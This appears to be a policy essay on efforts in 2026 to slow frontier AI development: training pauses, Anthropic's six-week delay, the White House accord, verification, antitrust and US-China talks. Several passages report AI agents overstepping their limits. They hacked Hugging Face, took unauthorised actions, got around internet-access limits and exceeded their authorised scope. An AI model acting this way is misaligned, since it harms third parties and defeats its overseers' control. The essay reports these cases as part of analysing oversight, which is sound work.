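The letter suggests that its signatories think they are in a coordination game, in which restraint is worthwhile if others join in. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because he thought the letter would help establish common knowledge that coordination may be needed. But the signatories asked for the means to slow down rather than an actual slowdown, and the letter did not bind any employer.

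### Pauses and promises in August and September 2026

The first training pauses followed accidents. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. On 18 August, OpenAI said that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic then disclosed a pause of several weeks in training unreleased models. The pause followed two incidents, including one in which its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions.

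Self-interest explains much of this, because a company whose agents attack other companies' computers risks lawsuits, investigations and lost customers whatever its rivals do. This is consistent with Tan's release model, in which a penalty that falls only on the company responsible still affects its decision. The pauses count against a broad reading of his prediction that a survivable accident would not make developers more cautious. But they lasted only weeks, and the companies paused training, while his prediction is about the decision to release.

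On 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) reports that Amodei thought a pause premature in 2023 but changed his mind because AI systems had begun to help build their successors and because of the attack on Hugging Face. He also argued for embedded evaluators, writing that Anthropic's own risk reports run to hundreds of pages but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

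*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI developers all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. The endorsements fit the view that the companies would prefer a joint slowdown to a race. But they are weak evidence that a slowdown will happen, because they gave no date or amount, and a company that meant to keep racing could have said the same. Altman's promise that OpenAI would also accept embedded evaluators has more substance, because the evaluators would make a breach harder to hide.

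OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models again later in September, after an agent had got around limits on its internet access. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. Customers would not want an agent that exceeds its authorised scope, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to hold the model back even if no catastrophe was possible. A private motive explains both decisions at least as well as pacing does.

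### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic's delay of its next model is the closest thing to pacing on record so far. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that the company had delayed the model's pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage of building a language model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no incident had caused the delay, and that its main purposes were to protect the model's weights (the numbers that define a trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment. He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

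UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of engineers from capability work to safety, security and related teams, and was moving more than 100 other employees. Smaller-scale research continued, which offset part of the delay.

In Gan's baseline, arriving six weeks late would lower one developer's chance of the prize from 33% to about 31% and reduce its expected payoff by about 4%. But the developer would also face less danger, which would offset almost all of that loss. This is true of any Nash equilibrium of this kind, because each developer has already chosen the pace that is best for it, and small changes from that pace barely affect its expected payoff. Since a racing developer would lose almost nothing by delaying six weeks, the delay doesn't show that Anthropic has stopped racing. A much longer delay would be better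 evidence.

The motive may also be partly private. A rival that stole the weights would get the product of Anthropic's most expensive work, so the company would want to protect them anyway. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" on 26 October, among the risk factors in the prospectus for its stock-market listing. The essay appeared eleven days after trading began. The share price rose about 7% that morning, though index funds also had to buy the stock that day.

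Tech Trenches mainly objects that no outsider saw the original schedule, so nobody can check that there was a delay. It still believes there was one, because false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk. Securities law is a partial commitment device here, since it discourages a company from inventing a delay but doesn't oblige the company to continue one.

Rivals had not matched the delay by early December. A few hours after the essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could surpass people, according to UA.News. That proposal is for later and does not slow development now. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Those releases are weak evidence of how Google will respond, because they came before the essay and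 rested on earlier work.

Anthropic also adopted a 14-day waiting period after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During that period, it won't use the model for research on more capable ones, though it may use it for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days. This would close a gap in the release delays discussed earlier, which would still let a developer use its finished system to build the next one before release.

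The rule's effect would depend on how often developers produce new models. If they produced one every 120 days, a 90-day wait would keep the newest model out of capability research for three-quarters of the time, and a 14-day wait would do so for about an eighth. Developers could weaken the rule by training fewer, larger models. If they produced one every 240 days, a 90-day wait would cover only three-eighths of the time, and each new model would go further beyond what developers already understand.

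### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI. Gan describes four layers of control that each company agreed to put in place:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they are aligned, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats
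- an internal team that makes sure these controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the results

The accord is voluntary and sets no penalties, though its text suggests that turning the steps into law over time may make sense. It doesn't require the companies to publish their audit results. It leaves each company free to decide how much compute to use for capability research, when to start training models and when to release them.

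Gan argues that the accord will not slow the race, because a developer that saves a month still gains as much as before. In his baseline, each developer still spends 50% of its compute on capability research. Audits can raise safety effort, but developers would offset part of the benefit, as they do with a safety requirement. Turning the four layers into law would make them binding but would not change these incentives.

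The argument is convincing about the accord's text but less so about its possible effects. Gan acknowledges that his model does not represent the audits themselves. An audit that found a serious fault might lead a board to delay an AI model, as OpenAI's own tests did with GPT-6.1 Astra. Audits could also support restraint if rival companies learned about one another's progress from them, but the accord does not provide for that.

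The companies met administration officials on 3 December to set dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they agreed to form the internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They also aim to have the board committees meet by then. None of these dates concerns the speed of development.

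### Verification and penalties

Amodei no longer relies on voluntary action for the industry as a whole. UA.News quotes him as saying, "The only way to ensure widespread compliance is to enshrine it in law." *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists Amodei's five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds its successors, and pacing the frontier. Only the last two directly affect the speed of AI development.

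Gan notes that equal compliance with a speed limit leaves every developer with the same odds of winning. A developer could still improve its odds by advancing in secret, so the limit needs inspectors. A large training run occupies a data centre for weeks and should show up in records of chip and electricity use. Telling capability research from safety research is much harder, and both Gan's common rule and Anthropic's 14-day wait depend on that distinction. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides for itself which research counts as which. An embedded evaluator with an employee's access could check those decisions, but would need enough expertise to dispute the company's description of its own work.

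Penalties have to outweigh the gain from cheating. In the example above, a developer that secretly spent 5% on research while its rivals kept to 0.06% raised its payoff by about 70%. Suppose a developer caught doing this would forfeit a share of everything it owned at the end. To deter it, the chance of detection multiplied by the share forfeited must be at least 42%. With an even chance of detection, the share would have to be about 83%. If the chance of detection were below 42%, even taking everything would not be enough. The fines in current laws are far smaller, so a regulator would probably need the power to stop a training run or block a release.

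Such powers also create a danger. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complained that Amodei's plan makes the regulator a single point of failure. Le Pogam also expects established companies to write the rules in their favour. Limiting only the largest developers would partly answer the second complaint, since newcomers would not be burdened. The limit would still have to cover any newcomer that reached the frontier, as soon as it did so.

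### Competition law

Developers could also agree on a common pace, but competition law may prevent it, because such law is normally meant to stop competitors from agreeing to produce less. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) examines this problem in the United States. It lists forms of cooperation ranging from joint testing and sharing incident reports to an agreement to pause if a model crosses a safety threshold. The legal concerns include fixing prices, dividing up markets, exchanging sensitive information and restricting output, which is the concern an agreed pause raises most directly.

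Felstead argues that the mere possibility of an antitrust case may deter companies from cooperating even where the law allows it. In 2024, Anthropic asked regulators for guidance on which kinds of safety coordination are lawful. That same year, the US competition authorities withdrew their joint guidelines of 2000, which recognised that cooperation between competitors can benefit consumers. Felstead proposes new guidance or legislation to protect responsible cooperation.

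Gan cites Justice Department guidance that already offers some protection by applying a "rule of reason" to qualifying research ventures and work on standards. This means weighing the benefits against the harm to competition rather than banning the arrangement outright. He would treat standards for safety and pace differently from agreements on prices or sales, but does not claim that an exemption would be harmless. Even the accord may raise concerns, because its signatories will meet regularly to set standards.

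There is also an economic reason not to exempt all agreements on timing from competition law. In the model by Choi and colleagues, coordination can prevent a premature release, but it can also bring a release forward when both firms would otherwise have waited. A competition authority could avoid the second outcome by allowing agreements to wait but not agreements on who releases first. If a law set the pace, companies would be following a statute rather than an agreement with one another, and most of the problem would disappear.

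### Foreign developers and the talks with China

A US rule would not bind developers in China. Amodei estimates that the US lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If US companies and officials refuse to fall behind, a domestic rule can delay development by no more than that lead. In Gan's model, a common delay of 12 months lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 47%, and a delay of 6 months lowers it only to about 61%. Neither figure includes any danger from Chinese systems. The full common rule, which delays the end of the takeoff period by 51 months, would be possible only if China slowed down too.

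The US and Chinese governments have begun to talk, but about other subjects. In September 2026, they agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, and they planned the next exchange for November. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements.

On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that a meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of them, and said the countries would go on competing. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because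 he wanted to preserve US leadership.

This agenda could reduce some dangers without changing the pace of development. Shared testing methods help a lagging developer avoid accidents that the leader already knows how to prevent. An incident channel lowers the risk that one government mistakes an accident for an attack. Neither lets a country see whether the other has sped up, and restraint depends on that information in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Fudenberg and Koh think their results may also apply to competition between the two countries.

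No court could fine a country for breaking a limit on the speed of AI development. Fudenberg and Koh cite proposals to enforce cooperation by threatening to sabotage or destroy a rival's data centres. The threat might deter a breach that both sides could see clearly. But if one side mistook ordinary computing for a secret training run, carrying out the threat could start a conflict over a breach that never happened. Reliable verification would therefore have to come first, and the topics announced for the talks do not include it.
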